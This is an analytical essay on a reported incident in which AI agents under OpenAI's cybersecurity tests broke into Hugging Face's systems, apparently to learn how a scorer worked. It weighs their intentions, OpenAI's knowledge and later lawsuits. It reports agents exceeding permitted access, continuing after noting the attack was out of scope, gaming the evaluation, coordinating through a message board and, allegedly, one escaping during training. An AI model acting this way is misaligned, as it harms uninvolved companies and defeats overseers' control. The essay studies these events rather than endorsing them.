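This evidence supports the assumption that intentions affect behaviour better than it supports the other four assumptions behind grading. The agents' theory about the scorer explains days of otherwise pointless work, and the veto seems to have stopped the email from being sent. But nobody tested this by changing one of the supposed beliefs to see whether behaviour changed. The investigators could not run the main model, and OpenAI had stopped all use of it by 25 July.

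The records also contain states that correspond roughly to beliefs, desires and intentions. An agent might note that the attack was off limits, hope to learn about the scorer, and promise another agent to run an experiment. The agent that tried to delay its experiment treated its promise as still binding. The distinction between purpose and knowledge also applies. The agents meant to get into Hugging Face's systems because that was how they planned to get the information. The trouble this caused the company did not help their plan, so it was not part of their purpose, even if they knew it would happen.

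We still don't know whether these states are real in Fodor's sense, because the investigation did not examine the model's internal activity. An interpretationist needs only a good explanation of the agents' behaviour, and would already have one. The evidence about special self-knowledge is even weaker, because the investigators read what the agents had written to themselves but could not question the main model and compare its answers with what it had done.

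These states were definite in some respects and vague in others. Many agents plainly meant to enter systems they had no permission to enter. It is much less clear whether they wanted answers or information about the scorer, and an offence that depended on that difference would be very hard to prove. The difference would not matter for an offence of knowingly entering a computer system without permission.

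### What a motive is for

People ask about an agent's motive for different reasons. One is to predict what it will do, which requires only a pattern that will continue, much less than an intention. If Wijk and colleagues are right, agents that knew the scorer checked only the flag would mostly have submitted their flags and left Hugging Face alone. If the agents wanted worked solutions, or wanted to help one another, many would have carried on anyway. Researchers could test this with another model without deciding whether it has real desires. In *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, The Decoder reports that METR had already documented 44 cases of agents from major developers acting against their users' intentions, which suggests that the broader pattern is not limited to one model.

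To repair a system, engineers need to know what caused the pattern. Telling agents how the scorer works might have prevented this attack, but would have left OpenAI with agents that cheat whenever cheating is easy. OpenAI instead attributes the attack to a combination of impossible tasks, persistence over long periods and messages from other agents, and says it will change its training, isolate its tests better and monitor models' reasoning. It also found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during the test could fall more than 100-fold with ChatGPT's instructions and software, which shows that the setting mattered a great deal, whatever the agents wanted.

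METR wanted investigations to cover how motives arise in training, but that question was outside the scope of its work at OpenAI. It may get another chance to study the question. According to Inc. Russia, OpenAI announced in November that it would give METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce access to experimental models, their earlier versions and training data. Apollo may study only models and training periods agreed in advance, and OpenAI can still withhold material.

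Blaming the agents requires more. The explainer *The Hugging Face Incident* says that if they had been human, the break-in would have been "multiple felonies". That is probably true of people who wrote what these agents wrote. The agent that noted the attack was out of scope and decided to continue comes close to recognizing a reason to stop and going ahead anyway. But the agents' published remarks are mostly about permission and rules, and seldom mention what the attack might do to anyone. An agent can learn that a rule forbids something without caring about the people the rule protects. It is also unclear whom to blame, since the runs have ended and hundreds of them shared the same model.

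### What the company knew

Whether OpenAI is to blame depends on what its staff knew, and the evidence for that is the usual kind, what they saw and how they responded. By OpenAI's own account, an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission in May. On 27 June, staff responding to a security alert traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run, and the staff on call advised that it didn't need to be stopped. On 5 July, others found that agents had taken control of the shared software store. OpenAI made repairs and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, the day before agents set up the new message board. OpenAI says the leaders in charge of incident response did not understand the significance of the agents' communication at the time.

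That defence may be true of the leaders, but it doesn't settle what the company as a whole knew, because different employees knew different parts of what happened. Senator Josh Hawley, who opened an inquiry in September, called it reckless that testing continued after OpenAI had detected the behaviour (Stanciuc, 2026, *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*).

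On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI for unfair competition and for creating a public nuisance. *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (CBS News) reports that he called the attack "the predictable result of an internal culture", rejected talk of rogue AI, and alleged that the company "ignored or missed" earlier signs that agents were escaping. Ignoring a sign requires noticing it, which points towards recklessness, whereas missing one is at most negligent. OpenAI replied that every major AI laboratory has faced the same problem and that the suit appears to single the company out. Neither claim, as described in *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (IBTimes UK), depends on what the agents wanted. No court has yet ruled on either claim.

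The agents' motives could still matter indirectly. OpenAI describes cheating on tests as a problem it has studied for years, so if the attack was an extreme form of cheating, the company had more reason to expect something like it than if the agents had developed a wholly new aim.

OpenAI also knew more after July. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the state alleges that on 20 September another agent escaped during training and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI allegedly detected this within minutes, but the run continued for two more hours before human reviewers stepped in. If so, the company could hardly claim not to have known what an escaped agent might do.
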